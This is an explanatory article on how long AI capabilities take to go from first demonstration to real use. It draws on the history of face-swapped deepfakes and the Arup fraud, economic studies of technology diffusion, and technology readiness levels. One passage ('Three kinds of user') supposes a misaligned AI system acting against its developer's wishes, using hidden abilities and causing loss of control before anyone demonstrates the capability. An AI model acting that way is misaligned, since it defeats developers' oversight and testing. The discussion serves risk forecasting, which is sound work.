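# How long AI capabilities take to go from demonstration to real-world use

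## What counts as a demonstration and what counts as deployment

Deployment lag is the time between the first demonstration of an artificial intelligence (AI) capability and some stated later event, such as the release of a product, routine use by businesses or the first serious harm. Forecasters use it to predict when the later event will happen, and governments, banks and security teams need it to estimate how long they have to prepare. Estimates for a single capability can differ by a decade, often between people who agree on the facts but measure from or to different events.

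Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "AI can now do X", which has several meanings that can become true in different years. A researcher may mean that a system did X once, on a prepared example, with a specialist at hand. A salesperson may mean that customers can buy a product that does X. A police officer may mean that criminals already use such a product.

### The chain of events

Between the laboratory and the wider world, a capability typically passes through these events:

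1. **First success in a test.** A system does the task at least once, perhaps under conditions its makers chose.
2. **Repeatable success.** The system does the task again and again, on examples that nobody picked to suit it.
3. **Release to customers.** The developer lets outsiders use the system, through an app or a connection for programmers.
4. **Availability without the developer's control.** Anyone can run the system on their own machines, and the developer can no longer watch, refuse or withdraw.
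5. **Routine use.** People rely on the system in ordinary work.
6. **First serious misuse.** Someone does substantial harm with it.

Real cases skip steps and reverse them, as the history of face-swapped video will show. Economists have long divided the process more coarsely into invention, innovation and diffusion, where diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a population.

A *demonstration* is the first documented occasion on which a system does a given task, under any conditions. A capability can exist for some time before anyone finds it, so a demonstration gives only the latest date by which it existed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success in a test proves a system can do at least that much, while a failure proves very little. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model,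 which at first could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in a standard security test. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several, so the first result had understated what the model could do.

Many demonstrations are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Barnett and Thiergart note that a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. It may do better or worse on real tasks, which do not come from the set.

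*Deployment* is use of the capability outside tests by someone who depends on the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by over 100 experts, defines it more loosely as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users. On that definition, a product counts as deployed on the day it goes on sale, even if nobody relies on it. The stricter definition distinguishes release from reliance, which can come years later.

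Events 3 and 4 differ in who holds the model. A *closed model* is one that people can use only through an interface its developer controls. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer scale. At one end stands Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders could not use at all. Midjourney v7, which people reach through an app, and Claude 4, which programmers can also build into their own software, come next. Further along are Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, and then systems whose makers publish the code and training data as well. For dating purposes the publication of the weights is the important step, because nobody can undo it. A hosting site can take a model down, but people who already have copies keep them, and they can strip out its safeguards. (Early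 in 2026 the same authors put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.)

### Face-swapped video, 2011 to 2026

A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or recording that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did. Face-swapped video is the best-known kind, and its history is long enough to test the definitions of demonstration and deployment.

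One candidate for the demonstration is *Video Face Replacement*, a December 2011 paper by Dale, Sunkavalli and colleagues. It described a system that took two ordinary single-camera videos, tracked the face in each with a three-dimensional model, laid one face over the other and calculated where the join would show least. A ten-second clip needed about 20 minutes of processing and a few minutes of human attention. The researchers showed people five-second clips and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each had come straight from a camera. Genuine clips averaged 4.3 and face-swapped ones 4.1. That is a striking result for 2011, but the conditions were favourable. The clips were small, and viewers could watch each only once. The faces had to stay within 45 degrees of the camera, the lighting in the two videos had to match, and hard shadows disrupted the tracking.

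This system used no deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that gave deepfakes their name. If the method matters, the first demonstration might instead date from November 2016, when *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Korshunova, Shi and colleagues, 2016) described networks trained to replace one person's face with another's in still images while keeping the pose, expression and lighting. A few months earlier, *Face2Face* (2016) had presented a way to transfer a person's expressions, live from an ordinary webcam, onto a face in an existing video, which changed the face's expression but not its identity. In July 2017 the University of Washington (2017) announced realistic video of Barack Obama, lip-synced to recordings of his own voice, and one of the researchers said that nobody had shown results of this type before. Dale and colleagues had already listed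 work from 1997 that refitted a speaker's mouth to new audio, so whether the 2017 result was a first depends on how realistic the video has to be.

Public use of deepfakes followed quickly. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford University, dates the Reddit forum for pornographic deepfakes to 2 November 2017. On 11 December, Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reported on a video that put the actress Gal Gadot's face on another woman's body. The Reddit user behind such videos had built his method from open-source software. FakeApp, an easy public tool, arrived in January 2018. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates it to early in the month, and VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) to the middle. People were therefore already using the technology abusively before FakeApp made it easier, and no company had released a product to customers.

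Large-scale fraud took much longer. In January 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like his firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Police told reporters that every other participant was fake, and the employee sent about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Fortune (2024) later identified the firm as Arup, the British engineering and design company. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, the fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance and never conversed with the victim on screen. They ended the meeting on a pretext and gave the remaining instructions by instant message.

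Other cases could count as the first large fraud. The same reply describes a syndicate that allegedly used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans from September 2022. Police called this their first detected case of the kind, but it involved only HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup sum. *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, in the South China Morning Post, describes an older and bigger scheme. Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, active since 2018, whose group had fooled an official identity check and issued false tax invoices with a face value of US$76.2 million. However, that group animated still photographs so that the faces nodded and blinked, rather than swapping faces in video, and the face value of the invoices does not measure the money lost. The Arup case therefore remains the better end point, although earlier cases in Hong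 Kong may have been recorded as ordinary fraud, because police there have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud only since 2023.

OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is a possible marker of routine criminal use. It describes how police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos to get past facial recognition. The entry is a machine-written summary. Its date, March 2026, is that of the report, so the trade itself must have started earlier.

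The table gives the lag for each pairing of a start with an end, to the nearest month.

| End point | From Dale and colleagues, December 2011 | From Korshunova and colleagues, November 2016 | From University of Washington, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum, November 2017 | 5 years 11 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| FakeApp, January 2018 | 6 years 1 month | 1 year 2 months | 6 months |
| Start of the Hong Kong loan fraud, September 2022 | 10 years 9 months | 5 years 10 months | 5 years 2 months |
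| Arup fraud, January 2024 | 12 years 1 month | 7 years 2 months | 6 years 6 months |
| Report of the Qingdao network, March 2026 | 14 years 3 months | 9 years 4 months | 8 years 8 months |

A lag is meaningful only when both its start and end points are specified. Depending on which events are chosen, the measured lag runs from four months to more than fourteen years. The claim that deepfakes took six years to become dangerous could refer to the interval from the 2011 paper to FakeApp or the one from FakeApp to the Arup fraud. Even with the end point fixed at the appearance of women's faces on the forum in 2017, the lag is about six years if measured from the 2011 paper, one year from the neural networks of 2016, and four months from the Obama video.

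The dates also do not explain the delay. The methods of 2017 may not have been enough for the Arup fraud, even though the conference was recorded and had no live exchange. The fraudsters had to imitate voices and fake several colleagues at once, whereas the Washington researchers had worked with genuine recordings of one much-filmed man. Improving the technology may have taken some of the six years after FakeApp, and criminals may have spent some of them working out whom to deceive and how. The public record does not show how long each took.

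### Three kinds of user

An ordinary firm usually has to wait for repeatable success, because it works with material it did not choose and answers to customers, insurers and courts when the system fails. Dale and colleagues had film-making uses in mind, such as dubbing, joining the best parts of two takes, and putting a star's face on a stunt performer. A studio that controlled its own lights and cameras could have met their conditions in 2011, but an editor with two pieces of old footage often could not, since it might be impossible to match the lighting.

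Malicious users can work with less capable or less reliable systems than legitimate users need. A fraudster chooses the victim, writes the script and throws away the attempts that look wrong. The group that stole from Arup's office did not need a system that could hold a conversation, because it arranged a meeting without one. An attacker needs to get past a lender's identity check only once, while the check has to be right about almost every applicant. This advantage shrinks when an attack allows only one attempt or exposes the attacker if it fails. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that capable attackers, such as states, may find it easier to pursue their aims directly than to extract help from a model that is no better than their own experts.

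The third kind of user is the AI system itself, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes. This kind of harm skips most of the steps in the chain, because the system needs no release, customers or published weights. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The starting point is also harder to identify. To judge misuse, testers need to find only what human attackers could get out of a model, but a system acting for itself might use abilities that no tester had found. The harm could then come before the demonstration, which would make the lag negative.

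### Delays that better models remove, and delays that they do not

Some delays come from limits in capability. They last while the system is too unreliable, slow, expensive or hard to operate, and they shrink as models improve. The 2011 face-swapping system needed someone to place markers on each face, adjust them before tracking began and outline the area to be blended in the first frame. Five years later, Korshunova and colleagues were trying to swap faces in real time without user input, and FakeApp soon made the technique available to people who could not have programmed it themselves.

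Other delays come from institutions or physical work. It takes time for a regulator to approve a product, a hospital to retrain its staff, or a builder to put up a factory. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One way to identify these delays is to ask what would still take time if a flawless model arrived tomorrow. The Arup fraudsters, for example, would still have needed bank accounts to receive the money (they used five) and an employee with the authority to send it.

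The boundary between the work AI can do and the work it cannot moves in both directions. The Qingdao network's videos helped fraudsters register false accounts, so AI was starting to do some of the work it previously could not. Defenders can also add delay. The Hong Kong government, for example, advises people to ask a caller to turn their head in front of the camera, which a recording cannot do on request. A forecaster who extends a trend in model performance therefore predicts only the part of the lag that depends on capability, and has to estimate the rest from other evidence.

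The date a capability becomes usable can differ from the date by which people should be ready for it. The first calls for a best estimate of when a named user could use the capability for a named purpose, with a range that reflects the uncertainty. The second depends on the earliest date at which serious harm is plausible, how long the preparations take, and how bad it would be to finish them too late.

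## How long earlier technologies took

Since at least the 1960s, economists have measured how long earlier technologies took to reach real-world use. Their averages range from about 8 years to more than 40, largely because some measure the time until the first sale, others until a fifth of the eventual market uses the technology, and others until it reaches the average country.

### From invention to first sale

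One of the earliest systematic measurements comes from the oil industry. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine processes for cracking, the splitting of heavy oil molecules to make petrol. He measured from the invention that first revealed the general idea to the first commercial operation. The median was 13 years, and the range ran from 5 to 24. (Enos gives the mean as 12.8 years, though the intervals in his own table average 12.1.)

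He then compiled a broader list of 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to the ball-point pen. He measured each lag from the earliest conception of the product in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial application or sale. The mean lag was 13.6 years, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.3. The median was 8 years, and 21 of the 35 took between 5 and 13. A few long lags raised the mean. The mechanical cotton picker took 53 years, the gyro-compass 56 and the fluorescent lamp 79, and without those three the mean drops to 9.

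Measuring only to the first sale also leaves out later improvements. In oil refining, Enos found that improvements made after the first commercial plant cut costs and expanded output as much as the original innovations had.

In a 1961 study of imitation among firms, Edwin Mansfield followed twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways from their first use by any firm. He found that half of the major firms in an industry had adopted them after 7.8 years on average, with a range from 0.9 to 15. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that most of these innovations required firms to buy new equipment. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper's 1982 study, a standard reference on how competitors enter new markets, tracked 46 new products by the number of companies making them. It does not date when users adopted the products, so it offers little help with deployment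 lag.

### From invention to widespread use

Lags are much longer when measured to widespread use. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers 13 technologies, including the car, the video recorder, the mobile phone, solar panels and nuclear power. It measures the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until use reached 20% of its peak, usually in one leading national market. The median was 32 years, and the range was from 20 years for the flat-screen television to 69 for the car.

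Technologies for generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for consumer and end-use products. Power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly. Products that did the job of an older product also tended to spread faster than those that needed a new market. Both comparisons are uncertain because they rest on only 13 cases. Regulation could outweigh other factors. Britain's efficient gas-fired power stations took 46 years in total, but European rules restricted burning gas for power from 1975 to 1990. After the first plant opened in 1990, they reached the threshold in five years.

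The longest averages come from comparisons across countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries and found a mean lag of 47 years after invention, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. The journal version (Comin and Hobijn 2010) gives a mean of 45. Use of a new technology usually grows fast at first and then more slowly, so they fitted a curve to each country's records and inferred the adoption date from its shape, instead of looking up the country's first steamship or telephone. If growth is slowing more sharply in Argentina than in the United States, they infer that Argentina started later. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships 25 years after the first American steamboat patent of 1788, and Nigeria adopted them 171 years after it.

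Fink and colleagues, writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 economies and found a mean of 41 years and a median of 36. Averages for individual technologies ranged from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships.

| Work | Sample | Start | End | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, oil cracking | 9 processes | Invention that revealed the idea | First commercial operation | Median 13 years | 5 to 24 years |
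| Enos, all industries | 35 products and processes | Conception in near-commercial form | First commercial application or sale | Median 8 years, mean 13.6 | 1 to 79 years |
| Mansfield | 12 innovations, 4 industries | First use by any firm | Use by half of the major firms | Mean 7.8 years | 0.9 to 15 years |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years | 20 to 69 years |
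| Comin and Hobijn, 2008 version | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Estimated adoption in each country | Median 35 years, mean 47 | Standard deviation 39 years |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 economies | Invention, or launch for mobile networks | Estimated adoption in each country | Median 36 years, mean 41 | Standard deviation 35 years |

In their cross-country work, Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variation in adoption lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. A forecaster therefore gains more from finding a comparable earlier technology than from refining an overall average.

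### Electric motors in factories

The standard explanation for why a working device can take decades to bring economic benefits comes from the economic historian Paul David. He argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that computers were repeating the history of the electric motor. Much of the factory detail behind his account comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire plant.

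Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept every shaft and belt. In a textile mill, one big motor might drive more than a thousand looms. This arrangement suited trades that needed cleanliness and steady speed, such as printing, but steam often remained cheaper in large plants.

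During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let them shut down one department while another worked late. It typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving barely reduced the total.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. This "unit drive" needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But it removed the overhead shafts, so roofs could be lighter, cranes could travel anywhere in the building, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery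 and workforce.

Even so, factories took another generation to adopt electric motors. Motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. David argues that adoption was slow because scrapping steam-powered plants that still worked made no financial sense. Electric designs spread first in expanding industries that needed new buildings anyway, and reached other industries as their old buildings wore out. Meanwhile, many firms added motors to their existing shafts, which left them paying for two systems and made the new technology look disappointing.

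The national figures fit this timing. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, describe a pause of about three decades in which American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour used to produce it. From 1919 this difference rose above 5% a year, and it increased in 13 of the 14 major branches of manufacturing. An increase across so many branches suggests a cause that most factories shared, such as electric drive, but it doesn't show how much was due to the motors rather than other changes in the 1920s.

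The electric motor was in use in a factory about a year after power went on sale, but it took close to four decades to have a visible effect on national productivity. The long delay fell mainly on firms that already had factories to protect. The Keating Wheel Company built a new factory in Connecticut in 1897, so it could lay out its shops in six separate wings from the start, which would have been very awkward with a central steam engine.

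### Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1945

Wartime governments have sometimes moved much faster, and the atomic bomb is the best-known example. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. That was less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, and the American effort was small for the first three of those years.

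The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, had enough money to try several methods at once. It cost about US$2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people. It built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium, before anyone knew which would succeed. Because the project had priority, construction crews could start building factories while physicists were still working out the science. Priority also freed the army from the usual requirements for a product, such as a competitive price, a licence or thirty years of safe operation.

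The Manhattan Project had money and priority, but it still had to wait for enriched uranium and plutonium. Making them took most of the budget, and there wasn't enough of either for a bomb until 1945. The first test came two years and seven months after Fermi's reactor showed that a chain reaction was possible. The bombing of Hiroshima followed 21 days after the test, which shows that the last step can be almost immediate when the user has prepared everything else in advance.

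Civilian use of the same physics took far longer. Gross and colleagues date the invention of nuclear power to 1941, the first commercial plant in France to 1959 and widespread use there to 1980. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977) also reports that civilian nuclear electricity took more than 20 years. Electricity companies needed plants that could run for decades at a tolerable cost, which wartime spending had not produced.

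Urgency did not speed up all technologies of the period equally. In Enos's list, the insecticide DDT took three years, from 1939 to 1942. The jet engine took 14 years from Frank Whittle's conception in 1929 to production at Rolls-Royce, but ten of those were in peacetime. The bomb is also a case selected for its success. Germany had a fission programme too, with the discoverers of fission close at hand, but had not built a working reactor by 1945. Some state and terrorist biological weapons programmes also spent heavily for little result. The Manhattan Project shows how fast a rich and determined state can move when the approach is sound, but it is not evidence that such programmes usually succeed.

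### How far to trust the averages

The civilian figures are also drawn from successes. Enos chose his cracking processes because they had succeeded, and Gross and colleagues left out failed technologies, partly because good data on them are hard to find. The averages therefore describe how long successful technologies took, and anyone applying them to a new invention has to estimate separately the chance that it never comes into use. Slow cases that are still unfinished, such as driverless cars, are also left out or counted as finished too early. Gross and colleagues count LED lighting at 24 years, though in 2016 it made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes and had not reached their threshold.

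Comin and Hobijn's cross-country estimates also leave out cases, but for a different reason. They had enough data for 1,278 pairings of a country with a technology, and kept 836. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Noisy records, civil wars and data that began too late all produced such results. The countries with the worst records may well have unusually long or short adoption lags, so the average of the remaining estimates could be too high or too low.

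Hindsight usually makes the lag look longer, because historians trace a finished product back to its origins, whereas forecasters start from a demonstration. Enos dates the fluorescent lamp from an experiment in 1859, but nobody then could have recognised it as the beginning of an office light. He calls his selection of inventions "quite arbitrary", and his figure for fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, bears this out. He counts 13 years from a 1929 patent, but that patent covered a general method for reactions in a bed of powder, and its owner applied it to cracking only in 1936. By his account, the oil companies that developed the process took six years after deciding to invent their way around a rival's patents.

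The choice of end point also affects the measured time. The car's 69 years end when use reached 20% of its peak, and American car ownership was still growing in 2014. If a market keeps growing for a century, its peak keeps rising, so the 20% mark comes later. *Innovation in energy*, Gross's slides on an earlier version of the energy review, required a power technology to supply 20% of a country's electricity. The median for power generation was 50 years in that version and 43 in the later one.

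Finally, the averages combine technologies that spread in different ways. Steamships, steel furnaces and power stations need large investments at every site, and the cross-country means also include the long wait before poor countries could afford them. Neither delay helps much in predicting how soon a computer program will get its first serious user in a rich country.

### Whether lags have shortened

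Comin and Hobijn found that the delay between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it shrank by 4.3 years, on average, for every decade later the technology was invented. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. Fink and colleagues estimate that the delay shrank by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or 67% over a century, and by 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that gaps in use between countries have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

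The steep recent figure deserves little weight. It rests on three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), which Fink and colleagues measure from commercial launch, whereas they measure solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 prototype. The average lags for those two are 56 and 37 years. Each new network generation also upgraded an industry that already had masts, customers and shops. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from a change in what the researchers measured.

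The data can also understate adoption lags for recent inventions. A technology launched in 2009 cannot show a 40-year lag in data that end in 2023, and countries that have not yet adopted it are left out of the lag figures. Gross and colleagues see signs that newer products spread faster but say that a larger sample is needed to confirm the trend. They add that their definition favours products whose markets are still growing.

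The evidence of a speed-up is even weaker for the interval from invention to first sale. The five eighteenth-century inventions in Enos's list, all textile machines or steam engines, took 6 years on average. The eight from the nineteenth century took 33, and the 22 from 1900 onwards took 8. The series therefore shows a dramatic acceleration if it starts in 1850 but none if it starts in 1765. The time a technology takes to spread from the leading countries to the rest, however, has probably shortened.

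### A starting estimate

Enos's list of 35 inventions supports a starting estimate of about 8 years to first commercial use, with roughly a one in six chance of more than 20, for inventions that eventually reach the market. For widespread use, an estimate of 20 to 40 years fits nine of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues examined, though power generation is likely to take 40 years or more, or close to it. When the benefit depends on rebuilding workplaces, the history of the electric motor suggests that a whole economy takes several decades to gain it and a new firm takes far less time.

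Anyone with a suitable machine can copy software in minutes, and no technology in these samples behaves quite like that. The closest are those that could use equipment already in place. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 6 years for the internet, which at first ran largely over existing telephone lines, and 51 years for the telephone. The internet figure depends on their choice of 1983 as the starting date. Counting from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET first linked computers, would make the lag 20 years. Ships, railways, cars and power plants are poor guides to software, except where an AI capability needs new physical infrastructure of its own.

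It is therefore safer to estimate each part of a capability separately than to apply one average to all of it. The historical lags are far too long where copying a program is enough. FakeApp appeared about two months after the Reddit forum for deepfakes, a shorter lag than any in Enos's list. If a user also needs a factory, a regulator's approval or a reorganised workforce, the historical lags are still the best first guess for that part. The fission case gives a rough lower figure of three years or so for building a new industry, measured from full priority to a usable product, for a government willing to pay for several methods at once.

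## Technology readiness levels and what they can tell a forecaster

Historical lags are measured from invention, but a forecaster usually assesses a technology that is already partly developed. Engineers describe its progress with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (successful operation). The levels are much more useful for recording where a system has worked than for predicting when it will work somewhere else.

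### The nine levels

NASA created the scale to compare the maturity of very different technologies. The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* dates the original seven levels to the 1980s and the full nine to a 1995 white paper. But John Mankins, who wrote the white paper, told the podcast Lab to Market Leadership that Stan Sadin had combined the ideas of "technology readiness" and "levels" in the mid-1970s. Mankins said he added levels 8 and 9 himself in the late 1980s.

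The European Commission Joint Research Centre's report *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) lists the evidence that a software project needs at each level. The table condenses that list.

| Level | Name | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Published observations and a research hypothesis |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Paper studies of a possible application, experiments with synthetic data |
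| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory experiments on small, representative data sets |
| 4 | Validated in the laboratory | Experiments on full-scale problems, with the parts roughly joined together |
| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | Tests in a laboratory altered to resemble the place of use |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype that handles large, realistic problems in a close simulation |
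| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | A successful field test |
| 8 | Complete and qualified | A debugged final system, with any certificates and licences that regulators require |
| 9 | Proven in operation | A final system that works in actual use |

A "relevant environment" resembles or simulates the real conditions of use. A system's level depends mostly on where it has worked, so a better score on the same laboratory test does not raise it. A demonstration can come as early as level 3, while deployment is at level 9.

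The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, helped make a technology's level on the scale a condition for starting projects. Mankins credits a 1997 GAO briefing with leading the Pentagon to adopt the scale. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) argued that a programme's success depends heavily on how mature its technology is at the start. Its examples include Ford's voice-activated controls for a Jaguar car and a submarine periscope that does not pass through the hull. Both technologies moved up the levels until the risk of including them in the product was low.

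*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) reports that by 2007 GAO was advising military space programmes to accept only technologies at level 6 or above, and noting that the best-run programmes aimed for 7. GAO's *TRA Guide* describes how agencies can assess their critical technologies at each decision point and draw up a plan to mature them.

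### How long each level takes

If each level took a known number of years, a forecaster could predict from a technology's current level when it would be ready for use. Several researchers have looked for such numbers. In 1999 Peisen and colleagues studied how long aeronautical technologies took to mature. In *Using TRLs to Predict the Future*, Schendt (2022) filled gaps in the records of nuclear weapons technologies, then measured how long they spent at each level, in quarters of a year.

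The most encouraging result comes from Kenley and Creque (1999), who followed technologies for stabilising nuclear materials. A panel of experts scored each technology once a year for three years, and by the end several were in use. The scores were a "powerful predictor" of the time remaining until operation. But the experts scored more than the technology itself, and the factors that mattered most included the facility's readiness and the safety of operating there. They were also judging a narrow group of technologies for a customer they knew well.

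Dubos and colleagues measured how far 28 NASA programmes overran their schedules. They divided each programme's extra time by the time originally planned, and grouped the programmes by their technology readiness level at the start. The last column of the table applies each group's average overrun to a five-year plan.

| Level at the start | Average overrun | Actual length of a five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
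| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

The biggest drop in average overrun comes between levels 5 and 6, which supports GAO's choice of threshold. But each average covers only about six programmes, and at every level at least one programme finished almost on time. An overrun also depends on how optimistic the original plan was, and a complex spacecraft may both use immature technology and be hard to schedule.

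Dubos and colleagues recommend that a programme starting at level 6 add at least 30% to its schedule, or 43% for an 80% chance of finishing on time. The 30% comes from a curve they fitted to all five averages, and is higher than the 20% they observed at that level. The 43% also assumes that overruns follow a bell curve, which they say they have too little data to establish. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, Conrow (2011) later re-examined their claims about risk and probability distributions.

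These percentages don't carry over directly to AI, because NASA has to get a spacecraft right before launch, whereas a software company can release a flawed product and fix it afterwards. The direction of the error does carry over. When a developer announces a launch date for something that has worked only in a laboratory, the date is more likely to be too early than too late, and the delay could be large.

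### A version for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the scale to software that learns from data. Such software can fail when the data change, even if nobody has touched the code. Their framework, MLTRL, has ten levels:

- **Levels 0 to 2** cover research. A team works out the idea and its mathematics, runs quick experiments on sample data, and then tests the method in simulated conditions.
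- **Level 3** turns the research code into a sound prototype.
- **Level 4** tries the prototype on real data from a possible application.
- **Level 5** hands the work from researchers to product teams. Projects often stall here because managers struggle to find money and staff for the next steps.
- **Levels 6 and 7** produce code fit for customers, check that it complies with the law, and connect it to existing systems.
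- **Level 8** tests the final system under expected conditions, for example by running it alongside the live service without acting on its output.
- **Level 9** is deployment, with continuous monitoring for changes in the data.

Each level ends with a review. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the laboratory. Engineers join the review panel at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. A system with several parts takes the level of its least mature part.

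The team also keeps a "TRL card", a short record of what the system can do and under what conditions. One example describes a tool that helps experts examine brain tissue for cancer. At level 4, it classified the five main types of brain cancer with over 97% accuracy. The card also lists three limits that a headline about the result would probably have omitted: a change of imaging equipment would require retraining the whole model, a human expert must take part, and nobody had validated the tool for other diseases.

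MLTRL also lets a project move backwards, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". A team may find a technical gap when it combines the parts, or a review panel may send a component back. Any change to a deployed system means it must return to level 7 or lower. The method behind the brain tissue tool was also used in a product that finds defects in metal surfaces. Differences in the data between sites upset the product's balance of false alarms and missed defects, so the team added checks for this. In a NASA project that uses cameras to find meteors, fireflies and other insects caused false detections at stations in Australia and New Zealand.

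These cases come from the framework's own designers, who had no comparison group of teams working without it. Their account of ordinary practice may be more useful to a forecaster. They say that companies by default take an existing model, train it a little further on their own data and deploy it, skipping levels 5 to 7. An AI product can therefore reach customers sooner than the scale would suggest, and become dependable later.

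### Rating each degree of generality

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine levels but rated each technology several times, once for each degree of generality. A robot that only vacuums floors is in many homes, while one that can do any household chore is barely a research idea. They ordered the versions of each technology from narrow to broad, with each able to do everything the previous one could. They rated each version by the work of the best team in the world, on the grounds that rivals copy digital technology quickly. Where the evidence was unclear or experts disagreed, they gave a range. The ratings nominally describe 2020, although the report cites work from 2021.

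| Technology | Narrow version | Rating | Broad version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cleaning robots | Vacuuming or mopping | 9 | Many different chores | 1 |
| Machine translation | Automatic, low quality | 9 | Automatic, high quality, any subject | 1 |
| Virtual assistants | Set written questions on one subject | 9 | Open-ended conversation, with anticipation of the user's needs | 1 to 3 |
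| Image and sound generation | Variations on familiar material | 9 | Original work in any domain | 1 to 5 in the chart, 2 to 6 in the text |
| Self-driving cars | Help for a human driver | 9 | No driver needed, within set conditions | 4 to 7 |

Several of the low ratings were soon out of date. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, became available for anyone to download in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Within about two years of the assessment, millions of people were using products that the report had placed mostly in the laboratory. (The first ChatGPT met only part of the definition, because it did not anticipate its users' needs.) By contrast, spoken assistants like Siri took about two decades to rise from levels 1 to 3 in the 1990s to levels 7 to 9 in the 2010s. The report had also called high-quality translation on any subject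 "a utopia" in the short or medium term, but language models now translate most ordinary writing between major languages well.

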